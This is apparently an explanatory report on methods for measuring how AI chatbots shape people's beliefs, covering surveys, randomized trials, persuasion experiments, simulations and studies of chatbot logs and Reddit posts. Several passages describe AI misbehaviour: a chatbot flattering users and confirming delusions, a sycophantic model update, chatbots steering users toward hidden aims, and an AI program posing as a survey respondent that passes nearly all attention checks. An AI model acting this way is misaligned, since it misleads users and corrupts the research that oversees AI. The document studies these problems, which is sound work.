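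An endorsement experiment avoids asking the sensitive question directly. Researchers ask everyone to rate a policy, such as prison reform, but tell a randomly chosen group that an organisation supports it. If the policy scores 3.4 out of 5 without an endorsement and 3.1 when people hear that foreign troops support it, the endorsement lowered the rating by 0.3 points, which suggests dislike of the troops. The result is a difference in ratings, not a percentage of supporters, and it could mislead if the endorsement changes what people think the policy involves.

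Lyall, Blair and Imai used endorsement experiments to study how civilians' attitudes depended on which side had harmed them. They surveyed 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces, the centre of the Taliban insurgency. People harmed by the coalition supported it less and supported the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the coalition. The researchers randomised the endorsements but not the harm, so harmed and unharmed civilians may have differed in other ways.

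*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) compared the two methods in Afghanistan and found similar patterns of support for the coalition among Pashtun respondents. The methods hide answers in different ways and have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a shared error less likely. Neither method helps with villages that interviewers cannot enter, or with interviews that never happened.

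Evaluators of AI could use list experiments to measure behaviour that people know about but might conceal, such as submitting an essay written by a chatbot or following its medical advice over a doctor's.

### Surveys of AI use

Surveys of AI users avoid most of the physical danger of surveys conducted during a counterinsurgency, but their results are still easy to misread. One example would be a finding that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who do not.

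That result would not show that AI companions make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to look for one. Imagine 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of the others, and it has no effect on anybody's loneliness:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI as a friend | 100 | 200 | 33 percent |
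| Do not | 100 | 600 | 14 percent |

The users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has had no effect on them. A third factor, such as moving to a new city, could also lead to both loneliness and AI use. A single survey could also make a helpful product look harmful, because AI companions might relieve some loneliness while their users remained lonelier than other people.

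Questioning the same people repeatedly shows which change came first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days and fill in a questionnaire after each session. The chatbot used information about some participants but not others. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

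However, every group talked to a chatbot, so changes that all of them shared might have come from the conversations or from answering similar questions five days in a row. Separating these effects would require a group that didn't use a chatbot. Five days is also too short to detect the slow changes that matter most for diffuse influence.

### Influence that people do not notice

Even a list experiment can uncover only what a respondent knows. A villager who hid support for the Taliban knew he supported them, but a chatbot user may not have noticed any influence.

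Asking people about their exposure to AI is only slightly easier. Banko notes that people forget events when asked about a whole year and report too many when asked about a very short period. Chatbot users will probably make the same errors. They also cannot report AI text they did not recognise as such, such as a colleague's memo or a product description.

A better survey would ask people about the subject itself, such as private schools, at two different times, without mentioning AI. Evaluators could then compare any change in their answers with the chatbot records of users who consent, as in the proposed test of flagged conversations. This could reveal a change that no respondent would have attributed to AI. It would not prove that AI caused the change, since heavy users might have changed their minds anyway.

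Researchers can also observe behaviour instead of asking about it. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task in which the AI suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and counted how many of the impossible ones participants accepted. They also asked participants how much they had disclosed, and analysed what they disclosed in their messages.

### Survey answers written by AI

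The invented interviews in Iraq were easy to spot because their answers did not fit together. Langer acknowledges in his reply that a fabricator would find it very hard to anticipate how answers to different questions should relate. A language model can do this easily. If it is told to answer as a 58-year-old farmer with a short-wave radio, it can report plausible listening habits and give nearly the same opinion when a question comes up twice.

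For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that filled in online surveys by itself, keeping a consistent identity and remembering its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents. This shows that such programs can get past the usual defences, but not how many answers in ordinary surveys already come from them.

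People on paid online panels have an obvious reason to let a program answer surveys for them. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and paid them 20 dollars an hour. They excluded 82 people for skipping too many questions or varying their answers too little. Those are sensible ways to remove bored humans, but a program that answers every question with realistic variation would pass both checks. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened.

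The problem is worse when the subject of the survey is AI's influence. Suppose that a share *f* of the responses come from AI programs. The survey will report

(1 − *f*) × human average + *f* × AI average.

If 50 percent of humans and 80 percent of the programs agree with a statement, and *f*, the programs' share of responses, rises from 2 to 12 percent over a year, reported agreement will rise from 50.6 to 53.6 percent. An evaluator might conclude from this rise that chatbots had persuaded people, although no human had changed their mind. A person who asks a chatbot to help with the answers creates a milder form of the same problem.

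Someone who only wants to spread a false result does not need any respondents. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had published invented election polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a candidate had shared them, according to the American pollsters' association (AAPOR, 2026). PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* reports that one betting market's estimate of that candidate's chances rose by about two percentage points within fifteen minutes of the post.

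Evaluators can still protect a survey by choosing people from a list of home addresses and interviewing some of them in person to check the online answers. If the two sets of answers agree in the first year and then drift apart, AI-written responses are one possible cause. Interviewers can use language models too, so pollsters would also need to publish individual responses with interviewer and supervisor ID numbers, as in the data that exposed the Iraqi patterns.

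## Controlled experiments

Surveys struggle to separate a chatbot's effect from other differences between its users and everyone else. Controlled experiments can do so, because chance decides who receives the treatment. If the groups are large, chance makes them alike on average, and researchers can estimate the effect by subtraction:

estimated effect = average outcome in the treated group − average outcome in the control group.

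Wartime aid often goes to places chosen based on how secure they are, so comparing aided with unaided villages usually reveals little about the aid's effects. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme was an exception.

### The National Solidarity Programme

*Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) studied 500 villages in ten districts. Under the programme, the country's largest development effort, each village elected a council of men and women and received up to $60,000 for projects such as wells, roads and generators. The researchers paired villages of similar size and geography and randomly chose one of each pair to join in late 2007. The other 250 had to wait until after the final survey in 2011. The researchers published their hypotheses before receiving the final data, so they could not pick out favourable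 results afterwards.

Interviewers asked men whether various officials acted in the interests of all villagers, or only in the interests of some villagers or themselves. The table gives the programme's effect, in percentage points, on the share who answered "all".

| | Midway (2009) | End (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Central government officials | 5.2 | 3.6 |
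| Judges | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| District governor | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Provincial governor | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Police | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Foreign soldiers | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Midway through, in 2009, the villages had their councils, but 82 percent of the projects were unfinished. Views of nearly every kind of official had improved, so an evaluator who stopped then would have reported a clear success. By the end, 99 percent of the projects were complete, but four of the six gains for civilian officials had shrunk by more than half. Beath and colleagues infer that villagers responded more to regular services and contact with the people delivering them than to the finished projects.

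The gains probably did not disappear altogether. The final estimate for the district governor has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 6 points. An alternative analysis, which let each pair of villages follow its own trend, found a final effect of about 3 points, clearly above zero.

Without the control villages, the results could also have been seriously misread. Between the two surveys, the share of men who thought members of parliament acted for everyone fell by about 10 points in the control villages and about 14 in the programme villages. Anyone who had surveyed only the programme villages might have concluded that the programme was turning people against parliament, even though opinion there was still about 2 points better than in the control villages.

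The evaluation did find one harmful effect. At the end, men in programme villages were less satisfied with their local leaders. The new councils existed alongside the customary authorities, and once the projects finished, nobody had made clear who was responsible for what.

### Why the effect differed between districts

The midway results depended heavily on location. *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2012) found that the programme improved attitudes to government and its allies by 13 percent of a standard deviation. But in two districts of the eastern province of Nangarhar, it brought no improvement, and approval of the president and the police fell. Before the programme began, half the villages there had had a security incident within ten kilometres, compared with 13 percent elsewhere. The researchers concluded that aid could win support in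 fairly secure areas but not where insurgents were already active.

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov later changed their explanation. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (2025) found that the programme reduced violence in the interior but increased it near the Pakistani border, where foreign insurgents were more numerous. Local fighters needed villagers for food, shelter and information, whereas foreign fighters could attack a project without worrying about losing local support. The team tested initial violence, ethnicity and opium production as explanations and rejected them, according to *Development programs in war zones* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association. The new analysis also used a wider range of military reports, including firefights, whereas the earlier one had used almost only reports of roadside bombs.

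The experiment assigned the programme to villages at random, so it is strong evidence that the effect differed between districts. It is much weaker evidence about why, because proximity to Pakistan was not randomised and the two border districts could share many other features that the other eight lack.

The 2025 analysis also found that the gains in the eight interior districts lasted for four years, which seems to contradict the 2013 report's finding that gains faded. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If support had risen by 4 points in eight districts and fallen by 3 in the other two, the average over all ten would be only 2.6 points.

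Even this experiment missed the most dangerous places. It included no districts in the south. Insecurity kept interviewers out of 26 villages at the midway survey, and at the end they could not interview male householders in 56 villages. The researchers had no answers from the places where the government's standing may have been lowest, as had happened in Vietnam when students could not enter the worst-rated hamlets.

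The findings of other studies of aid in civil wars vary just as much. Zürcher (2020) reviewed 36 cases, most of them from Afghanistan or Iraq, and found 14 in which aid increased violence, seven in which it reduced violence and eight in which it had no effect. These cases concern violence, which can fall without any change in what people think of their government.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

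Experiments with chatbots are much easier to run, and some have found large immediate effects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model condensed each description into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating of 50 or above then had one of several versions of a conversation with an AI and rated the statement again immediately afterwards.

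| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people) | Argued against the belief with evidence | 10.9 |
| | Did so after participants learned that it would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| | Did so in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| | Did so in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| | Gave facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| | Tried to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
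| Second (903 people) | Argued against the belief with evidence | 14.6 |
| | Sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
| | Discussed an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

The unrelated conversations are the most important comparison, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Subtracting the 1.4-point fall after those conversations leaves about 13 points that the argument itself caused. The first experiment had no such control group, so a point or so of each of its figures might have occurred anyway. It also could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the larger fall after shorter replies may be due to chance.

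Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Telling people beforehand that the AI wanted to change their minds made no clear difference, so disclosure may offer little protection against a chatbot with good arguments. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint and heard the full argument ended below it.

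The style of an AI's answers also affects how much they change people's beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed how certain people were but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. In a surprisingly large number of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it.

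Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to matter less than many people expected. Akbulut and colleagues describe large experiments on political persuasion, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, in which personalisation had only a small effect compared with the model's size, its post-training and the rhetorical strategy it was told to use.

A chatbot can also steer people who only asked for practical advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that in some groups had a hidden aim. They then analyzed the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. The results did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs had moved. Such methods may therefore label conversations consistently without measuring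 the chatbot's influence on beliefs.

### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes of the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured moral judgments two weeks later. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral they found scenarios such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with one that kept to neutral subjects.

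The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were at 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. Ratings that started below 5, which came from only 26 of those people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the neutral scenarios hardly changed.

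Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme when repeated. The average first rating was about 6. If ratings of this kind have a reliability of 0.8, a repeated rating will on average be four fifths as far from that average as the first. Without any conversation, scenarios first rated 7.5 would average 7.2 the second time (6 + 0.8 × 1.5), and those first rated 3.2 would average about 3.8 (6 − 0.8 × 2.8). That would account for roughly half of each immediate change.

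The flat ratings of the neutral scenarios do not rule out drift, because that group mixed high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. A better comparison would use only neutral scenarios that started equally high or equally low. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

The paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks has little support, since the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small at first and had disappeared by the follow-up. The paper also infers that participants did not notice the influence from the fact that they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But they could have noticed that a chatbot was arguing for something and still found it as likeable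 and convincing as the other.

### Repeated use

Diffuse influence would come from months of ordinary use, but experiments on repeated use are rarer. In a five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had their answers to a long questionnaire. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions. The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones.

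On the first day, participants in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. This was true of the group whose chatbot had a memory even though it had nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the instructions to personalise replies, which the third chatbot did not have. The gap narrowed over the week, so a one-day experiment would have exaggerated it.

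The study's most worrying result is that participants in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the third, the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the difference between the groups, at least for experts. The fall in the other two groups is harder to interpret because the study had no group without a chatbot.

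Another 2025 trial, by Kirk and colleagues, also had mixed results. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, a chatbot that behaved as though it wanted a relationship had some effect on users' attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not change users' enjoyment or social and emotional health, but led them to see the AI more as a friend than as a tool.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a longer trial, also published in 2025, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to it and what kind of conversation they had. People who used it more tended to be lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, so this finding, like a survey result, can't show whether heavier use caused the loneliness.

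### Why the effects cannot be multiplied by the number of users

The thirteen-point change in belief that Costello and colleagues measured cannot be extrapolated to a billion people, because their experiment paired people who held a conspiracy belief with an AI instructed to argue against it. Ordinary users choose their own subjects, and many have no such belief to discuss. If one user in 100 had a conversation like this in a year, the average change across all users would be about 0.13 points, even if none of it faded. Usage logs can help estimate how common such conversations are, which an experiment cannot do.

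Participants in an experiment hear a chatbot argue one side for ten minutes and then give a rating, whereas a voter who hears the same argument in March will also hear replies from relatives, newspapers and perhaps another chatbot before voting in November. Effects in opposite directions, like those of Teng's chatbot, can also largely cancel out in the population's average.

Effects also fade, which makes repeated conversations add up to less than their sum. Suppose a user has one conversation a month on a subject, each conversation moves their opinion by *e* points, and a share *k* of the accumulated change survives until the next one. After *n* conversations the total change is

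*e* × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*).

If one conversation a month moves opinion by 2 points and none of the change fades, the total after a year is 24 points. If half of the accumulated change remains after each month, the total levels off at 4 points. If 90 percent remains, the total reaches about 14 points after a year and eventually approaches 20. An experiment that ends with the conversation cannot measure how much of the change lasts, which matters as much as the size of the first effect.

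Multiplication could also give too low a figure, because it leaves out people who never used the chatbot but heard its arguments from someone who did.

### How spillover hides an effect

Spillover of this kind also distorts the experiment's results. In a town where 50 percent of people support a policy, an experiment might randomly give half the residents a chatbot that raises their support by 5 points. If conversations with them then raise support in the control group too, the measured difference between the groups will be less than 5 points.

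| Share of the effect that reaches the control group | Support in treated group | Support in control group | Estimated effect | True average change in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 percent | 55 | 52 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 80 percent | 55 | 54 | 1 | 4.5 |
| All | 55 | 55 | 0 | 5 |

As the chatbot's influence spreads, the estimated effect shrinks while the true change in the town grows. In the last row, the whole town has moved by 5 points, but the experiment finds no effect. When participants talk to one another, a null result is therefore poor evidence that a technology has no influence on their community.

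Spillover can also inflate an estimate. Beath and colleagues considered whether control villages might resent the government for leaving them out. If support in a control group fell from 50 to 48 for that reason, a true effect of 5 points would look like 7.

They relied mainly on distance to keep effects from spreading between villages that received different treatments. They grouped villages within a kilometre of one another and, with some exceptions, gave every village in a group the same treatment. Researchers studying AI could similarly assign whole schools or workplaces instead of individuals, but effects could still spread because students and employees also talk to people elsewhere and read the same websites.

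Members of a control group may also obtain the treatment themselves. In Afghanistan, only five of the 250 control villages received the programme by mistake, and eight of the 250 chosen villages did not receive it. Take-up in the two groups therefore differed by about 95 percentage points, so a true effect of 5 points would appear as about 4.7. If researchers gave everyone in one group a chatbot today, and 70 percent of the other group already used one, the difference would be 30 points and the same effect would appear as 1.5 points.

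Asking the control group to stop using chatbots would help, but the experiment would then measure the effect of giving them up after years of use. Participants might keep opinions they had already absorbed from chatbots, and their colleagues would still send them AI-written text. This is one reason to supplement experiments with a monitoring programme that follows large groups of people over time.

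### Simulated populations

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by using language models in place of people. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated online discussions among 200 language models, each with a profile based on a real Reddit user's history of opinions. They added 80 AI agents that argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds.

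The results varied widely by subject. Opposition to capitalism ended 33.2 points higher than in a simulation without the agents, opposition to abortion 12.5 points higher, and opposition to feminism only 0.5 points higher. In the abortion discussion, 20 agents had no detectable effect, but larger numbers did. When the researchers removed the agents after ten rounds, only about 1 point of their effect remained at the end, compared with 5.5 points when they removed them after 30 rounds.

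These results are about language models, and He and colleagues call them illustrative. Their checks found that the simulated users adopted their assigned opinions reasonably well and followed fairly realistic paths. But a model can copy what a Reddit user has said without responding to a new argument as that person would. Shen and colleagues ran a related test, asking leading models to predict how much their 1,035 human participants had changed their beliefs. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for only 9 to 25 percent of the variation, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

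A simulation can still show that a mechanism is possible and suggest what to look for in people. The results from He and colleagues suggest that a few persuasive agents may have no effect, that a larger group may succeed, and that a change may last after the agents leave if they stay long enough. Researchers could test all three ideas by placing different numbers of AI participants in discussion groups of consenting people, removing the AI participants at different times, and asking the people for their opinions several months later.

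## Usage logs and public posts

An experiment can measure how much a certain kind of conversation changes people's beliefs, but not how often people have such conversations in ordinary life. AI companies can find out because they have the conversation logs. Everyone else has to rely on what users post publicly or agree to share.

### How Anthropic graded 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a user's own judgement, which they call disempowerment. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

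- Distorted beliefs: the AI leads the person to think the forest is degraded scrubland.
- Distorted value judgements: the person knows the facts, but the AI presses them into the view that economic needs should come first.
- Distorted actions: the person wants to protect the forest but submits an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't reflect this.

No researcher read the conversations. The team used Anthropic's own models, in four steps:

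1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as technical help. This left 110,233, or about 7 percent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe.
3. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it and deference to its authority.
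4. Opus described the behaviour in the flagged conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the team could study common patterns.

The table combines rates from the paper with approximate ones from Anthropic's shorter summary. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
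| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, and its users and answers resembled Claude's, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief daily. The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe. Software conversations made up about 40 percent of the total, and under 1 percent of them received those ratings.

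In the flagged conversations about beliefs, Claude seldom invented false information. More often it agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on the answer. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which makes the ratings hard to check, because a transcript in which Claude agrees that a user's partner is manipulative looks the same whether or not the partner is.

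To test the grader, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters picking at random from four levels would come within one level of each other 62.5 percent of the time.

A test of 50 conversations also reveals little about rare errors. The rate of 1 in 1,300 comes from about 1,140 conversations that Opus rated severe, out of the 110,233 it graded. If Opus wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations it graded as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a sample of 50 would probably contain none of them. In a separate check, the small model made the opposite error, discarding about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. The published rates are therefore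 rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

### Potential and actualised disempowerment

The ratings from mild to severe measure what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates an opportunity for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. They call disempowerment "actualised" when the user adopts a false belief, or makes a judgement or takes an action that conflicts with their own values.

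The grader looked for signs of this in what users wrote. Some told Claude it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them and they regretted sending it. Such signs appeared in about one in 10 conversations rated moderate or severe for beliefs, and in about one in 50 of those rated moderate or severe for actions.

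Sharma and colleagues think these counts are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. But they could also include false alarms. A user who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may have learned something true, and the team had only a handful of clear examples to check this part of the grading against.

For diffuse influence, the larger problem is that the grader is meant to detect striking conversations and would probably rate a slightly slanted answer "none". Using one Claude model to grade another makes this worse, because if both acquired the same mistaken view in training, the grader would not detect the error.

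### Approval and the rise over time

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. In all three categories, conversations graded moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their own values. People may therefore approve of harmful advice until they see its consequences, and they have no reason to withdraw their approval if they never recognise a belief as false.

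This supports the suspicion, raised by OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, that training on approval can favour the wrong answers. It doesn't show that users prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They gave it up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, and had it choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so using it to select replies neither worsened nor reduced the problem.

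The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, but the increase took place gradually over several months. Personal subjects also became more common, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

A change in the mix of feedback could also have produced the rise. If better models led to fewer complaints about basic failures such as broken code, flagged conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback even if their number stayed the same. This is one of several explanations that Sharma and colleagues could not separate. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, leaving it with a good random sample for one week in December but none for the year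 before.

### What a single transcript leaves out

The study treated each conversation separately. Asking Claude once whether to send a difficult message to a friend is not unusual, but a user who asks before every message for six months may have stopped trusting their own judgement. Each of those conversations might still be graded as mild on its own. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about mental health, where a single mention of depressive thoughts means something different from a steady increase in them over many sessions.

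A transcript also doesn't show what the user believed a month earlier, what they did after the conversation, or what they would have come to believe without the chatbot. Someone who brings Claude a theory about being followed might have grown more convinced of it anyway, through friends or an online forum.

### A monitor for public posts

Outsiders can't read company logs, but many users describe their experiences in public. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, used software to sort 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT by topic. The posts dated from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent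 in April 2025.

In the team's analysis, both trends turned upwards when GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. But the method allowed the trends to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would have dated the change to a release even if it had begun a few weeks before or after. Dai and colleagues note that ChatGPT's memory feature had arrived in April 2024, and they don't formally claim that GPT-4o caused the change.

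They also designed a monitor called PuLSE, which could have followed the forum as the posts appeared:

1. Software learns a set of topics from the posts so far.
2. Someone chooses which topics to watch.
3. Each day, the monitor tests whether a topic's share of new posts has risen more than 5 percent above its past level. A topic that made up 1 percent of past posts would have to exceed 1.05 percent.
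4. When the topics no longer describe new posts well, the software learns a new set. In a replay of the three years, this happened three times.

Testing every day makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of giving at least one in ten independent checks. PuLSE therefore uses tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, post by post, that a topic has grown. The odds are set so that, if the topic hasn't grown, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten dollars. A test that raises an alarm at ten dollars therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false one.

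For the topic that makes up 1 percent of posts, a suitable bet would multiply the gambler's money by about 1.9 for each post on the topic and by about 0.99 for each other post. If the topic's share doubled to 2 percent, the gambler would typically reach ten dollars in about a week at the forum's average of 125 posts a day. Slower growth in the share would take longer to detect.

In the replay, the therapy topic first set off an alarm on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the result depended on the set of topics. The software had already found a topic about ChatGPT as a therapist in March 2023, but that version described later posts too poorly to ever set off an alarm. An evaluator who kept the original definitions for consistency would have missed the growth.

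The researchers also chose to test therapy posts after they knew that emotional use had become important. Someone running the monitor in 2024 would have had to pick that topic from a list of 64. Watching more topics usually delayed the alarm by only a few weeks, so the claim of early detection is reasonable for anyone who was already paying attention to therapy. But OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, and *The Washington Post* ran an article on AI therapy four days before the alarm date, so the alarm would not have been the first warning. The monitor could have added evidence that the use was growing.

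Even that evidence concerns posts, which don't rise and fall with use. People post about what seems new or moves them strongly. Posts about programming became less common on the forum, probably because programming with ChatGPT had become too ordinary to mention or because programmers had moved to specialised forums.

### OpenAI's 1.9 percent

In September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, OpenAI published a study of 1.5 million conversations with it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls it the most comprehensive study of consumer use to date. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, a category the study describes as companionship and social-emotional issues. Emotional use was more prominent on Reddit. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5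 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of these posts (30.5 percent) involved therapy or emotional attachment.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things, messages and complaints. If emotional users made up 1.9 percent of all users, they would have had to complain at roughly 23 times the rate of other users to produce 30.5 percent of the complaints. That is plausible when a company takes away something they regard as a companion and other users notice only a change of tone.

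The 1.9 percent figure is a share of messages, so it also doesn't show how many people are involved. If all users sent the same number of messages, and all the emotional messages came from people who sent no other kind, those people would number about 13 million of the 700 million users. A figure for one period can't rule out a rising trend, since the share could have tripled from 0.6 percent and still be small at 1.9 percent.

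The same OpenAI study also sorted messages by what users wanted. Nearly half asked for information and 40 percent asked for a task to be done. The rest, a little over a tenth, were "expressing", for example saying how they felt without seeking any particular result. Depending on the definition, a researcher could therefore report emotional use in OpenAI's data as 2 percent or several times that.

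### What insiders and outsiders can see

Anthropic could read what Claude had written, whereas a Reddit user describes a conversation from memory and may leave out the embarrassing parts. Anthropic also knew how many conversations took place, so it could calculate rates, but nobody can calculate from Reddit posts what share of ChatGPT users rely on it for therapy. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and most of those who post on the ChatGPT forum do so only once. People also won't post about influence they don't notice, such as a gradual change in their views on immigration, so public posts are nearly useless for measuring it.

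Outsiders had better data on change over time than Anthropic did, because Reddit posts stay public for years and Anthropic had already deleted the ordinary conversations it would have needed to measure a trend properly.

Anthropic's stake in the result affects how far others can trust it. The company defined disempowerment, supplied the grader and decided what to publish. Its paper includes findings that reflect badly on its product, such as the higher approval for flagged conversations, which is evidence against a crude attempt to look good. But readers can't know whether it left other analyses unpublished. Anthropic has released its grading instructions, so a rival or a university could apply them to other conversations, but no outsider can regrade the same 1.5 million. Anyone can collect the Reddit posts again and dispute how the Berkeley team sorted them.

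### Donated transcripts

Users can also download their own chat histories and give them to outside researchers, who can then read the actual words of the conversations, usually across the user's whole history instead of one session. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 conversations this way from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study recruited people who do small paid jobs online, and a program removed names and contact details before each upload.

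The researchers had users' whole histories, so they could separate a change in users' behaviour from a change in who the users were, which Anthropic's feedback data did not allow. They compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which these people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81 percent of them. The comparison leaves out anyone who gave up on ChatGPT early.

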